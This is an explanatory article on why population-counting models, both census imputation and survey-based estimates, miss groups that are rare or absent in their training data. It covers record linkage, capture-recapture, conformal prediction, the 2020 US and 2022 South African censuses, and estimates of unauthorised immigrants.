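# How counting models perform on populations far from their training data

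## What does it mean for a population to lie outside a counting model's training data?

Counting models are statistical and machine-learning models that produce, or help produce, a count of people or households. Governments use them to fill gaps in a census, for example when a household never returns its form and nobody answers the door. Aid agencies use them to estimate the population of districts where the last census is decades old. Both fit the model to past cases with known answers, which are its training data, and then apply it to cases where the answer is unknown.

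People lie outside a counting model's training data when their circumstances are rare in those data or absent from them. This is often true of undocumented residents, households at nonstandard addresses, speakers of other languages, and workers in informal economies, whose jobs come without contracts or payroll records. The model relies on new cases resembling old ones. If it was fitted to a million ordinary households, it will usually do well on the next ordinary household, but that success is little evidence that it will do well on a family in a converted garage whose members appear in no tax file.

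### Three counting tasks

The narrowest task is to decide how many people, if any, live at an address. The usual tools are regression and the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, each of which makes a series of yes-or-no splits on the predictors. In *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics*, Brown, Heggeness and Murray-Close (2023) estimated the whole US population from administrative records, the data that government programmes collect for their own purposes. Some people had several addresses in the 2019 and 2020 files, so the researchers used a random forest to give each address a probability of being the person's home on census day, 1 April 2020. They then scaled each person's probabilities to sum to one. A hypothetical person with a probability of 0.7 in one county and 0.3 in another would add 0.7 of a person to the first county and 0.3 to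 the second. They fitted the forest to 2018 records linked to the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large annual household survey, so the training data excluded anyone who appeared in only one of the two sources.

A second task is to estimate how many people live in an area. Analysts take places where a survey team has counted everyone and relate those counts to features visible from above, such as building footprints or lights at night. Some use regression on measurements of these features, while others use image networks, which are neural networks that take the satellite picture itself as input. The model then estimates the population of places that no team has visited.

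Officials also want to know how many people belong to categories such as noncitizens, the unemployed and informal workers. Brown and colleagues used model predictions to fill in citizenship where no record gave it. Language models can also help by sorting written job descriptions into occupation codes. Errors carry over from one task to the next, because the category model can't classify a person whom the address model left out.

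### Record linkage

Much of this work depends on record linkage, which means deciding whether records in different files describe the same person or address. *The Person Identification Validation System (PVS)* (Wagner and Layne, 2014) describes how the Census Bureau does it. Software first splits names and addresses into parts and standardises them, so that Bob becomes Robert and "Street" becomes "ST". It then compares each incoming record with a reference file, field by field. Each field's weight depends on two probabilities: *m*, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees by coincidence when they do not. If surnames agree in 95% of true pairs and 0.5% of false ones (invented figures), agreement on surname multiplies the odds of a match by 190. In the classical theory, pairs above an upper threshold are linked, pairs below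 a lower threshold are not, and an analyst reviews those in between. In production the Bureau normally sets a single threshold, which removes the middle band. A record that links receives a protected identification key, an anonymous number that stands for the same person in every file. The reference files come from Social Security data, to which the Bureau later added the taxpayer numbers that the Internal Revenue Service issues to people who owe tax but cannot get a Social Security number. Someone with neither number cannot receive a key. Brown and colleagues had to work around this rule for their 2020 estimate, so the Bureau grouped the records without keys into clusters that each seemed to describe one person and gave each cluster a substitute key.

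### Rare, differently related or absent

A counting model uses predictors *x* (age, type of building, number of tax records at the address) to predict an answer *y*. The training data have a mix of people, *p(x)*, and a relation between the predictors and the answer, *p(y | x)*. Either can differ in the population where officials use the model.

Suppose only the mix differs. A group is rare in the training data, but its predictors mean what they mean for everyone else. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose model for tables of data, produces it artificially by sampling cases according to their predictors alone, which leaves *p(y | x)* as it was wherever cases remain. The standard repair is to reweight, giving each training case the weight

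*w(x) = p*<sub>target</sub>*(x) / p*<sub>training</sub>*(x)*.

In an invented city, converted garages make up 5% of homes but only 50 of 10,000 training cases, or 0.5%. Each garage gets a weight of 10, so the 50 households count as 500. This works on average, but any oddity among those 50 households also counts tenfold. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how models fail on subgroups, distinguishes a rare kind of person from a rare answer, such as a household of eleven. Rare answers are a separate problem because the fitted model is biased towards common ones.

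Reweighting does not help when the predictors relate to the answer differently in the group than in the training data. A lack of wage records is good evidence that someone is out of work in a town where every employer runs a payroll, but poor evidence in a town of street vendors. Adding cases from the first town only reinforces a rule that is wrong for the second. *Change is Hard* classes this as a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to a changed mix of people and a part due to a changed relation between predictors and answer, and tests this method on models that predict employment from census data. The split is useful for budgeting because reweighting old data costs little, while a changed relation may require a predictor that nobody recorded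 or new fieldwork in the target population.

Some people are absent from the training data altogether. For them *p*<sub>training</sub>*(x)* is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and reweighting is impossible. The model will still produce a number for such a household by extending patterns it learned from others, but no one can tell from the training data whether that number is right.

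Real populations mix these conditions, and methods designed to handle them only partly succeed. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) stress-tested its method by carrying income estimates from one US state to another. The method did much better than weighting alone, but its stated ranges still missed the true value too often for California, New York and Tennessee, even though one survey covered all of these states.

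Undocumented people can fall under all three headings. Those who file taxes appear in the records, though in smaller numbers than their share of the population. Those who crossed the border without inspection and have had no dealings with government may not appear in any records. Brown and colleagues add that noncitizens, especially visa holders, may be more likely than citizens to have left the country between their last record and census day. If so, a tax or visa record is weaker evidence that a noncitizen is still present, and a model can count people who have left while missing residents.

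When an address is nonstandard, the home itself is often missing from the data. Brown and colleagues could not link the addresses of 19.8% of noncitizens in their records to any address in the 2020 census collection list, compared with 5.7% for citizens. The Census Bureau generally does not try to collect answers from homes missing from its address file. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it scheduled fieldwork for September 2026 to find and classify accessory dwelling units, which are small second homes on an existing lot. Rural records pose a different problem because they often give a post office box or a rural route instead of a physical address. The Indiana Lawyer's *Simulation suggests 2020 census missed many noncitizens* reports that this was a main reason a records-based count was low in rural areas.

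Speakers of other languages are more often rare in the training data than absent from it, but tools made for English can change what their data mean. The Bureau's name software uses a table to change Bill to William and Chuck to Charles. If such a table had only English nicknames, one person recorded as both Paco and Francisco would look like two people. Informal workers are absent from payroll files by definition. When a survey does reach them, the usual signs of employment mislead, as they do for street vendors.

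The groups also overlap. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research on the *colonias*, immigrant settlements along the Texas-Mexico border, where irregular addresses, limited English, complex households and worries about confidentiality occur together. A training set could contain a fair number of cases with each trait but almost none with all of them.

### Calibration, and how an average can hide a group

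Many models attach a confidence to each answer, and officials may use it to decide which households to visit. The confidence is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right.

Suppose an agency's model gives an answer for each of 10,000 households, always with 90% confidence. Of these households, 9,500 are ordinary, and the model is right about 92% of them, or 8,740. The other 500 are unusual, and it is right about 52% of them, or 260. In total, 9,000 of the 10,000 answers are correct, which matches the stated 90% confidence. The model is therefore calibrated overall but badly overconfident about the 500 unusual households, for which its answers are little better than a coin toss. These households are 5% of the total but account for 24% of the errors. A rule that accepts any answer above 85% confidence would accept the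 model's answers for all 500 without a visit.

The effect on the count depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose households average 2.5 people and each wrong answer is off by one person. Suppose also that the model adds a person as often as it drops one among ordinary households, so those errors cancel, but that every error among the unusual households drops a person. The agency then misses 240 of 25,000 people overall, slightly under 1%, but 240 of the 1,250 people in the unusual group, or 19%.

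### The 2020 US census by group

The US census shows a milder version of the same pattern. Errors in it matter because House seats, legislative districts, more than $2 trillion a year in federal funds, and local planning for schools and hospitals all depend on the count, according to Lee and O'Hare (2024), writing for Georgetown University's Center on Poverty and Inequality. Census and survey records are also used to train later models, so a group that the census misses may be underrepresented in their training data too.

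The standard measure of such error is the net undercount, which is the number of people missed minus the number counted wrongly or twice, as a share of the true population. The Census Bureau estimates it by running an independent survey after the census, called a post-enumeration survey, and matching the respondents to census records. For 2020, the Census Bureau (2022) reported a national net undercount of 0.24%, or 782,000 people. The standard error was 0.25 percentage points, so the figure was not statistically different from zero. The rates for particular groups were much larger.

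| Group | Net undercount, 2010 | Net undercount, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 4.88% | 5.64% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.54% | 4.99% |
| Black or African American | 2.06% | 3.30% |
| Children aged 0 to 4 | 0.72% | 2.79% |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | −1.02% | −1.28% |
| Non-Hispanic White | −0.83% | −1.64% |
| Asian | 0.00% | −2.62% |

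A minus sign marks a net overcount. Every 2020 rate in the table differs significantly from zero except the one for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The rise in the Hispanic undercount since 2010 was statistically significant, while the rises for Black residents and for people on reservations were not. Renters had a net undercount of 1.48% and homeowners a net overcount of 0.43%.

The national figure is small because large errors offset one another. The survey estimated that the census omitted 18.8 million people. These omissions were offset by about 7 million erroneous records, most of them duplicates, and about 11 million records whose details the Bureau had filled in statistically, some of which stood for people among the omissions. Subtracting both from the omissions leaves a net undercount of less than a million. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) warns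 that a census with a nearly correct total and wide gaps between groups could be less equitable than one that missed 1–2% of everybody. Seats and formula funds are shares of a fixed amount, so a uniform undercount would leave most shares roughly unchanged.

Gaps between states matter for the same reason. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports results ranging from a 5.04% net undercount in Arkansas to a 6.79% net overcount in Hawaii. States cannot use these results to change their counts.

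Even these rates may be too low for the people hardest to find. For children under five, the Census Bureau has a second benchmark, built mainly from birth records. Its *Most Counties Had an Undercount of Young Children in the 2020 Census* uses that benchmark to estimate a net undercount of 5.46%, nearly double the follow-up survey's figure. No equally complete register exists for adults without legal status. Brown and colleagues point out that people who refuse the census may also refuse the follow-up survey, and that both miss hidden dwellings. They also note that the Bureau had published undercount rates for only one of the traits it uses to mark people as hard to count, housing tenure. It had published none for limited English, which is another of those traits.

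Legal status may soon matter more to the count. In 2020 the Bureau counted foreign citizens living in the country at their usual home, whether or not they were there legally. In September 2026 it proposed leaving noncitizens without a green card out of the 2030 totals that decide House seats, and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity, according to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026). Comments closed on 2 November. In its comment, the Latino civil rights organisation MALDEF (2026) objects that the Bureau also said it might ask about legal status, and proposed using tax and other administrative records to verify or fill in answers. If the Bureau adopts that plan, a mistaken record or a modelled guess about a person's status could decide whether that person counts towards a state's seats. Dropping the race and ethnicity questions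 would also make most of the table above much harder to produce for 2030.

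## Why can a model miss people while its test scores look good?

Developers usually test a counting model by fitting it to some of the cases with known answers and checking how often it gets the rest right. The test cases come from the same lists as the training data, so the test leaves out anyone who is on none of the lists. The model can be wrong about all of these people without affecting its score.

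People who appear on only some lists are also scarce in the test data, and linking the lists makes them scarcer. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has two lists, a tax file and a health register. Each list includes each of the 900 easy-to-find people with probability 0.9, and each of the 100 hard-to-find people with probability 0.3. For any one person, being on the tax file doesn't affect the chance of being on the health register. On average, the tax file then holds 840 people, 30 of them hard to find. If an agency trains its model only on people it can find on both lists, much as Brown and colleagues trained theirs on records that linked to a survey, it gets an average of 738 people, only 9 of them hard to find. The hard-to-find group is 10% of the town, 3.6% of the tax file and 1.2% of the training data.

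Suppose the model is right about 95% of the easy-to-find people and 50% of the hard-to-find people. Its score on test cases from the linked data is 94.5%, but its accuracy across the town is 90.5%. If it were wrong about every hard-to-find person, the test score would fall only to 93.8%, but accuracy across the town would fall to 85.5%. If neither list included any of the 100, the test score would be 95% however badly the model did on them. A similar gap arises when a census office decides which homes to visit, because the office has no answers from unvisited homes to check a model against.

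### Estimating how many people are on neither list

Statisticians do have a way to estimate how many people two lists both miss. They call it capture-recapture, after its use in counting animals, or two-list estimation. A post-enumeration survey relies on it, with the census as the first list and the survey as the second. If *n*<sub>1</sub> people are on the first list, *n*<sub>2</sub> on the second and *m* on both, the estimated population is

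*N = n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*.

If the second list is a fair sample of the town, the share of its people who are also on the first list should equal the share of the whole town on the first list.

In the invented town, the formula gives 840 × 840 / 738, or about 956 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 948 to 964. The true figure of 1,000 is well above that range. Together the lists include 942 people, and the formula adds 14 for those on neither, but 58 people are on neither list, and 49 of them are hard to find.

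The estimate is too low because the second list is not a fair sample of the town. Most people on it are easy to find, so the first list includes 88% of them but only 84% of the town. For each person, being on one list was independent of being on the other, but both lists favour the same people, so across the whole town being on one list predicts being on the other.

The interval does not reveal the undercount, because it reflects only chance in who got onto each list and is calculated as if the formula were correct. In a city of a million people with the same mix, the estimate would be about 956,000, give or take 265 people. More data would narrow the interval relative to the estimate, but the estimate would still be 4.4% too low.

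If the 100 hard-to-find people can never get onto either list, each list has 810 people, 729 are on both, and the estimate is 900. This is the worst estimate, but the data look better than before because 90% of the people on each list are now also on the other.

Errors in record linkage have the opposite effect. If the agency's software fails to link 5% of the people who are on both lists in the original town, *m* drops to about 701 and the estimate rises to 1,006. This is very close to the truth only because two unrelated errors happen to cancel.

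### An assumption that the data cannot test

This weakness extends beyond the two-list formula. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) treats the problem as one of missing data and splits the probability of the observed lists into two parts. The first describes how the people on the lists are spread across them, and analysts can check a model of that against the data. The second concerns the number of people seen, *n*, which should be close to *N*(1 − π<sub>0</sub>), where *N* is the population size and π<sub>0</sub> is the chance that a person is on no list. Analysts can't determine both *N* and π<sub>0</sub> from *n* alone. For example, the 942 people seen in the invented town are compatible with a population of 956 of whom 1.5% are on no list, with 1,000 and 5.8%, or with 1,884 and 50%.

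To get a single answer, the analyst has to add a rule that derives π<sub>0</sub> from the overlaps among people who were seen. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues call this rule the identifying assumption. With two lists, it is usually that the lists are independent. With three, it is usually the weaker assumption that any association between two of the lists is the same among people on the third list as among people missing from it. A third list with the same probabilities would raise the estimate for the invented town to roughly 980. In the case of people who can never get onto a list, the estimate would still be 900.

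Two models can fit the data equally well and give population estimates that differ by any amount. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues criticise the common practice of choosing among models by how well they fit, because the models often make different identifying assumptions and comparing fit cannot show which assumption is right. They want analysts to state their assumption, defend it using knowledge of how the lists were made, and vary it to see how much the estimate changes. They argue that nobody should produce an estimate from the data if no assumption can be defended.

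That advice is hard for a government to follow. A ministry still has to decide how many vaccines to send to the town, and if its statisticians decline to give an estimate, it will probably plan for the 942 people on the lists. That effectively assumes nobody is missing, which is less believable than independence. The advice makes more sense as a reason to stop publishing a single number with a narrow interval.

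### Reporting bounds

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for such an alternative, called partial identification. The analyst first finds the range of answers the data allow with no assumptions about the missing people, then adds assumptions one at a time to show how much each narrows that range. Stronger assumptions narrow it more, but fewer people will believe them.

The method is simplest for a share. Suppose 80% of the people sampled for a survey answer, and 30% of those who answer are informal workers. The true share is 24% if none of the others are informal workers and 44% if all of them are. Without an assumption about the people who didn't answer, the survey can't narrow that range, and a larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow it either.

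A count is harder because the number of missing people is unknown. In the invented town, the lists show that there are at least 942 people, but any upper limit has to come from outside information. An analyst might use the number of dwellings, or set a limit on how strongly being on one list is associated with being on the other. The odds ratio measures this association. It is the odds that someone on the first list is on the second, divided by the same odds for someone not on the first. The ratio is 1 if the lists are independent, and the estimated number of people on neither list grows in proportion to it. If local officials think the ratio is between 1 and 5, the estimated population is between 956 and 1,012, a range that includes the true figure. If they think it is between 1 and 3, the range stops at 984 and misses the true figure, because the actual ratio is about 4.1.

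Bounds can also fail. In the version of the town where 100 people can never get onto a list, the odds ratio would have to be about 12 to give the right total, and few officials would think to allow for that. The advantage of bounds is that their assumption is explicit, so someone who knows the town can dispute it.

### South Africa's 2022 census

South Africa's 2022 census shows how much a population count can depend on the independence assumption. The national statistics office, Stats SA, put the net undercount at 31.06%. The previous highest reported figure, in Comoros in 2017, was about 10 percentage points lower, according to TechCentral. Stats SA adjusted the count using a post-enumeration survey of 840 small areas. Stats SA's *Post-enumeration Survey (PES) 2022* (2023) gives the following preliminary figures, in millions, for people in private homes, with survey results scaled up to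 the whole country.

| | In the census | Missed by the census | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 24.11 | 17.07 | 41.19 |
| Missed by the survey | 12.45 | 8.81 | 21.26 |
| Total | 36.56 | 25.89 | 62.45 |

The census column leaves out 1.65 million erroneous records and 5.75 million with too little information to match. The total of 62.45 million comes from the two-list formula. Stats SA then calculated separate adjustments for different classes of people, which brought the figure to 61.37 million. Adding the 0.66 million people whom the census had counted in hostels, prisons and similar quarters gave the published population of 62.03 million.

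One person in seven in the table, or 8.81 million, was in neither the census nor the survey. That number comes entirely from assuming that the census and the survey were independent. Stats SA lists this assumption and explains it as meaning that it managed the two operations separately. Separate management stops one team from influencing the other, but both teams can still be refused at the same gate. In SAnews' *Statistics an important tool for service delivery* (2026), deputy minister Nonceba Mhlauli describes gated estates, secure complexes and high-rise buildings that fieldworkers struggle to enter, and residents who worry about privacy. Moultrie and Dorrington (2024), in *The 2022 South African Census*, add that earlier censuses had trouble with informal settlements, where maps were poor, and with migrants afraid of deportation. All of these obstacles would hamper both a census and a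 follow-up survey, which would make the two-list total too low.

Yet Moultrie and Dorrington, demographers at the University of Cape Town, think the published total is about a million too high. They compared it with earlier censuses and with records of births and deaths, and found too many people over 50 and implausibly large white and Indian populations. Failed matches are one possible cause, since they inflate a two-list estimate. On the figures in the table, missing 2% of true matches would turn a real population of 61.2 million into an estimate of 62.45 million.

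Several problems could have caused matching errors. Fieldwork that Stats SA had planned for 26 days took 87, and 118 in the Western Cape. The survey asked about a night in late June, more than four months after the census night in early February, and people had moved, died or been born in between. Among the people Stats SA matched, the ages recorded in the census and the survey agreed 87% of the time, down from 94% in 2011.

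These errors are large compared with the published uncertainty. Stats SA's 95% interval for the national population runs from 61.84 to 62.22 million, a width of 0.38 million. An odds ratio of 1.1 instead of 1 would add 0.88 million people to the total in the table.

The calculation of the interval is also disputed. The survey's preliminary estimate of the undercount had a 95% interval of 28.00% to 31.20%, but the final estimate had one of 31.05% to 31.07%. Moultrie and Dorrington point out that the 2011 census had half the undercount and its survey sampled a similar share of areas, yet its interval extended almost two million people either side of its total. They suspect an error in the calculation. Stats SA says it has verified the figures and that a larger undercount does not by itself make the estimate less precise. That is true in general, but it does not explain why the interval narrowed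 so much between the preliminary and final estimates. Even a corrected interval would leave out the errors from dependence and failed matches.

The problems are worse in small areas. Stats SA used a classification tree, a model that splits people into groups by traits such as sex, age and type of area, and gave each group its own adjustment factor. This assumes that the census missed the same share of a group wherever its members lived. The undercount in the Western Cape was 35.58%, which corresponds to an average adjustment factor of about 1.55. If enumerators had counted all 50,000 residents of a hypothetical town there, applying that factor would raise the town's count to about 77,600.

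Something like this may have happened in Beaufort West, a municipality in the province's dry interior. Its published population rose by 47% between 2011 and 2022, from 49,585 to 72,972. Moultrie and Dorrington looked at satellite images and found far too little new housing in the main town to hold the extra people, while average household size had stayed at 3.8. Voter registration rose by 13%, while the adult population in the census rose by 55%. Johannesburg had the opposite problem, with a census figure 20.5% below Stats SA's mid-year estimate. The census and the mid-year estimates differed by more than 10% in 25 of the country's 52 districts. Mid-year estimates can also be wrong, especially about migration, but that would not explain the Beaufort West figures.

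The survey excluded homeless people and people in prisons, hospitals and student residences, so it provides no evidence of how many of them the census missed. It also left areas with fewer than 25 dwellings out of its sampling frame and gave other areas extra weight to compensate.

The census found 2.4 million people born abroad, but Moultrie and Dorrington consider its migration figures too low and their age pattern implausible. Answers about country of birth were also unstable. For people matched between the census and the survey, the two answers disagreed 42% as often as randomly paired answers would have. The count of migrants matters politically. The Zimbabwean's *Migrants make up just 4% of SA’s population, official data shows* (2026) reports that the head of Stats SA presented the 2.4 million figure at a symposium in June 2026, and that a Zimbabwean community group cited it against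 claims that foreigners are overwhelming the country.

Stats SA first called the criticism "unfounded and misleading", in *Statistics South Africa Responds to Concerns over Census Data Quality* (2024). It later described the evidence on small areas as convincing, though it warned that voter rolls miss people who have moved and that satellite images can't show crowding. In *Clarity on Census 2022 Phase 2 release* (2024), it said it would not release the census data on income, employment, deaths and births, but that the rest was fit for purpose. That claim may be fair for the national total if users allow for an error of a million or more, but it is much harder to defend for a place like Beaufort West.

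### Conformal prediction: a range for each household

An agency may also want a range for each household or district, to see which answers are doubtful. One popular method is conformal prediction, which can put a range around the output of almost any model. Its simplest form has four steps.

1. Set aside some cases with known answers, and fit the model to the others.
2. Apply the model to the cases set aside, and record the size of each error.
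3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% ranges from *n* cases, take the error in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new household, report the model's answer plus or minus that error.

With 99 cases set aside, the agency would use the 90th smallest error. If that error is two people and the model predicts five residents, the range is three to seven.

If the new household comes from the same population as the 99, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will have wide ranges.

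The interval hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of cases the agency might have put aside. With one particular set of 99 cases, the long-run hit rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. The guarantee is also an average over households, so the method can reach 90% overall while its ranges miss the true value for almost every household in a small group.

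Take the invented city from the previous section, where converted garages are 5% of homes but 0.5% of the training data. The agency sets aside 1,000 cases, of which 5 are garages, and finds these errors:

| Error in people | Ordinary homes | Converted garages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 905 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 3 |

The error in position 901 is one person, so every household gets a range of plus or minus one. That range would contain the true count for about 90% of homes in a city with the same mix as the training data. In the real city, if these errors are typical, the ranges contain the true count for 91% of ordinary homes and none of the garages, or 86% overall.

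### Ranges for a different population

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) adapts the method for a population with a different mix of people. It weights each error by *w(x) = p*<sub>new</sub>*(x) / p*<sub>train</sub>*(x)*, the same ratio that statisticians use to reweight training cases, then finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies. That total includes the new household's weight. The household's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large to be safe.

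In the invented city, each garage gets a weight of 10 and each ordinary home about 0.955, which raises the threshold from one person to two. The ranges now contain the truth for 99% of ordinary homes and one garage in five. Weighting has brought the city's average back above 90%, to 95%, but most people in garages still get a wrong range.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that the correction also makes the hit rate more variable, because weighting reduces the effective number of cases. A common rule of thumb estimates that number by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, the 1,000 cases in the example count as about 711.

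If the agency moves to a district made up entirely of converted garages, only the five garages have any weight among the households with known answers. The 90% threshold then falls on the new household's infinite error, so the range covers any number of people. A finite 90% range needs at least nine garages with known answers. An infinite range at least doesn't mislead officials, because it shows that they have too little evidence.

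When the training data contain no garages, the weight is undefined and there are no errors to reweight. An analyst can still get a finite range by merging garages with a similar type of home, or by capping the weights to keep the calculation stable, but the range's stated hit rate is no longer guaranteed.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the ratio, as *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) states. Analysts can estimate the ratio if they have predictors for a sample of the new population. Such a sample often doesn't exist for undocumented residents, and the purpose of the count may be to find out how many of them live in a district.

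Weighting also requires the predictors to relate to the answer in the same way in both populations, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes in its treatment of the method. The earlier example of a town of street vendors breaks this condition, so even perfect weights would not restore the hit rate there. Combining weighting with other corrections can still fall short on real data, as *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* found for three US states.

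Agencies can also change the population, for example by using a model's answers to choose which homes to visit next. The new cases then depend on the old data, and the ordinary weighted method does not account for this. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a version with weights for one round of such feedback, but it still requires the relation between predictors and answer to stay fixed.

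### Why no method can guarantee a range for every kind of household

An official deciding whether to send someone to a particular garage would want a 90% guarantee for households just like that one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that such exact guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the population.

Once a model uses exact age, income and location, hardly any two households share a profile, so the agency may have no known answer for anyone exactly like the new household. Similar households might be a good guide, but relying on them assumes that the answer changes smoothly from one profile to the next. A method that has to work for every possible population cannot assume this. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), researchers had shown by 2005 that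 such a method can meet its guarantee only by giving ranges too wide to be of any use.

An agency could get around this by setting a weaker goal, such as a 90% hit rate in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population. Aiming for 99.5% overall would achieve that, because even if all the misses fell on one such group, they would affect at most 10% of its members. But the ranges for everyone would have to be wide enough to miss only one household in 200, and smaller groups would still have no guarantee of a 90% hit rate.

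The 2025 paper instead treats the miss rate as varying across profiles, and limits a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rates. In the earlier example of 10,000 households, the model was wrong about 8% of the ordinary households and 48% of the unusual 5%. The plain average of those miss rates is 10%. Squaring the rates before averaging and then taking the square root gives 13%. A limit on this second figure would therefore penalise a model for concentrating its errors on a few households, but officials could not use it to identify those households.

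An agency that knows in advance which groups it is worried about can run the four steps separately for each. Ranges for converted garages would then depend only on errors in converted garages, and the 90% guarantee would apply to that group, as long as the cases set aside are a fair sample of it. The agency has no such cases for people on none of its lists until someone goes out and finds some of them.

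## How well can models count people without legal status?

The main US surveys ask people where they were born and whether they are citizens, but not whether they have permission to live in the country. There is no complete register of people without legal status, so demographers estimate the number by subtraction. Researchers at the Census Bureau have also tried to identify these people individually in administrative records.

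### The residual method

Demographers call the subtraction the residual method. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Unauthorized Immigrant Population Reached a Record 14 Million in 2023* (2025) describes the steps.

1. Use surveys to estimate how many immigrants live in the country.
2. Estimate how many of them live there lawfully, using official counts of admissions and estimates of deaths and departures.
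3. Subtract the lawful number from the total.
4. Raise the result to allow for people whom the survey missed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a survey finds 46 million foreign-born residents and admission records imply that 34.5 million of them are lawful. Subtracting leaves a residual of 11.5 million. A 5% error in the survey figure is 2.3 million people, which shifts the residual by 20%. A 5% error in the lawful figure shifts it by 15%.

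The subtraction multiplies a percentage error in the foreign-born total by the ratio of that total to the residual. The ratio is 4 in this example and about 3.7 on Pew's figures for 2023. It is higher where a smaller share of immigrants lack legal status. In a state where one immigrant in ten lacks status, a 5% error in the total would change the residual by 50%.

The lawful figure is less reliable than it looks, because it combines good records of who arrived with poor records of who left. In *Following Years of High Border Arrivals*, the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, describes calculating its figure by adding up every year's legal admissions and subtracting estimated deaths and emigration. Errors in the emigration estimates can build up over decades. If a million lawful immigrants in the invented example had left without the analysts knowing, the true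 residual would be 12.5 million instead of 11.5 million.

The last step has the same difficulty as two-list estimation, since the survey can't show how many people it missed. The invented 11.5 million becomes 12.8 million if the survey missed 10% of people without status, and 14.4 million if it missed 20%. Evidence conflicts on how large the correction should be. Brown and colleagues cite a 2015 Census Bureau study that found the American Community Survey missed at most 800,000 foreign-born people. They also cite a 2020 comparison in which Homeland Security's estimates of noncitizens exceeded the survey's by 3.4 to 4.7 million between 2007 and 2015.

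The Census Bureau weights the survey answers to add up to its own population estimates, so the survey is not an independent count of immigrants, and arrivals missing from those estimates are missing from the survey totals too. In December 2024 the Bureau raised its estimates of recent migration after adding data on people admitted under humanitarian programmes. Pew Research Center's *Methodology B* (2025) reports that Pew then raised its estimate of the unauthorised population in 2022 from 11.0 to 11.8 million. For 2023, Pew duplicated the survey records of some recently arrived households and adjusted the weights of others until the data matched the new totals. These changes added about 1.9 million people, equal to 0.6% of the US population but 14% of Pew's unauthorised total.

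### How many people do the estimates give?

Pew Research Center estimates that 14.0 million unauthorised immigrants lived in the United States in July 2023. The Migration Policy Institute estimates 14.7 million for mid-2023 and 15.8 million for mid-2024. The Center for Migration Studies of New York has a lower estimate for 2024, 14.6 million, according to News From The States. The Department of Homeland Security estimated 11.39 million for January 2018, and the series it published in April 2024 stops at January 2022, before much of the recent growth.

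Pew's count of 14 million unauthorised immigrants includes people the government already has on file. About 6 million had some protection from deportation, including 2.6 million asylum applicants and 650,000 people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to people from countries in crisis. Pew includes them because the protection is temporary and the government can withdraw it, as it has since done for several groups.

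Pew notes that its estimates are generally consistent with those of other organisations, and with birth records, school enrolment, tax data and Mexican censuses. The records are useful evidence, but agreement between the organisations is weaker because they subtract similar counts of lawful immigrants from the same survey.

The estimates also agree less about which countries these people came from. Pew estimates that 680,000 came from India in 2023. India is not in the Migration Policy Institute's top ten for 2024, which puts the Institute's estimate at no more than 342,000, the figure for tenth-placed Ecuador. The Institute estimates that there were 5.25 million Mexicans in 2019, while Pew estimates about 4.3 million. Two totals can be close because differences like these partly cancel, so the error in the number of Indian or Mexican residents is likely to be much larger than the totals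 suggest.

Formal uncertainty ranges are wider than the differences between organisations' estimates. Brown and colleagues report two such ranges, both from 2021. Van Hook and colleagues varied the assumptions about survey coverage, emigration and deaths, and put the undocumented population between 7.0 and 15.7 million with 95% probability and between 9.1 and 12.2 million with 50% probability. Mira and Bollinger looked at people who had skipped the questions that identify the foreign-born. Depending on how they treated the missing answers, they estimated 7.3 to 18.3 million undocumented people in 2019 and 19.7 to 38.7 million noncitizens, compared with an official survey estimate of 21.7 million noncitizens.

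Both ranges describe the population before its recent growth, so they can't be used to judge the estimate of 14 million. But if the uncertainty is still about as large in proportion to the population, a difference of a million between two current estimates means very little.

### Did the population fall in 2025 and 2026?

Estimates after 2024 depend mainly on the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. It has about 3% as many cases as the American Community Survey and too little information for a comparable residual estimate. The monthly survey showed 53.3 million immigrants in January 2025 and 51.9 million in June, a drop of about 1.5 million. According to News From The States, it also showed almost 3 million fewer noncitizens in June 2026 than in January 2025.

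Pew Research Center attributes most of the drop in early 2025 to a real fall in the unauthorised population, possibly by as much as a million, as deportations rose and some immigrants left on their own. It says falling response to the survey might explain part of the drop, but doesn't estimate how much.

The effect could be large. The Bureau weights the survey to match population totals by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but not by immigration status. If immigrants become less willing to answer, the weights of other people rise to make up the total. As an illustration, if the whole country were one weighting group and immigrants' response rate fell by 3% relative to everyone else's, the survey would show about 1.35 million fewer immigrants even if nobody had left. Immigrants who answer but say they were born in the United States would add to the error.

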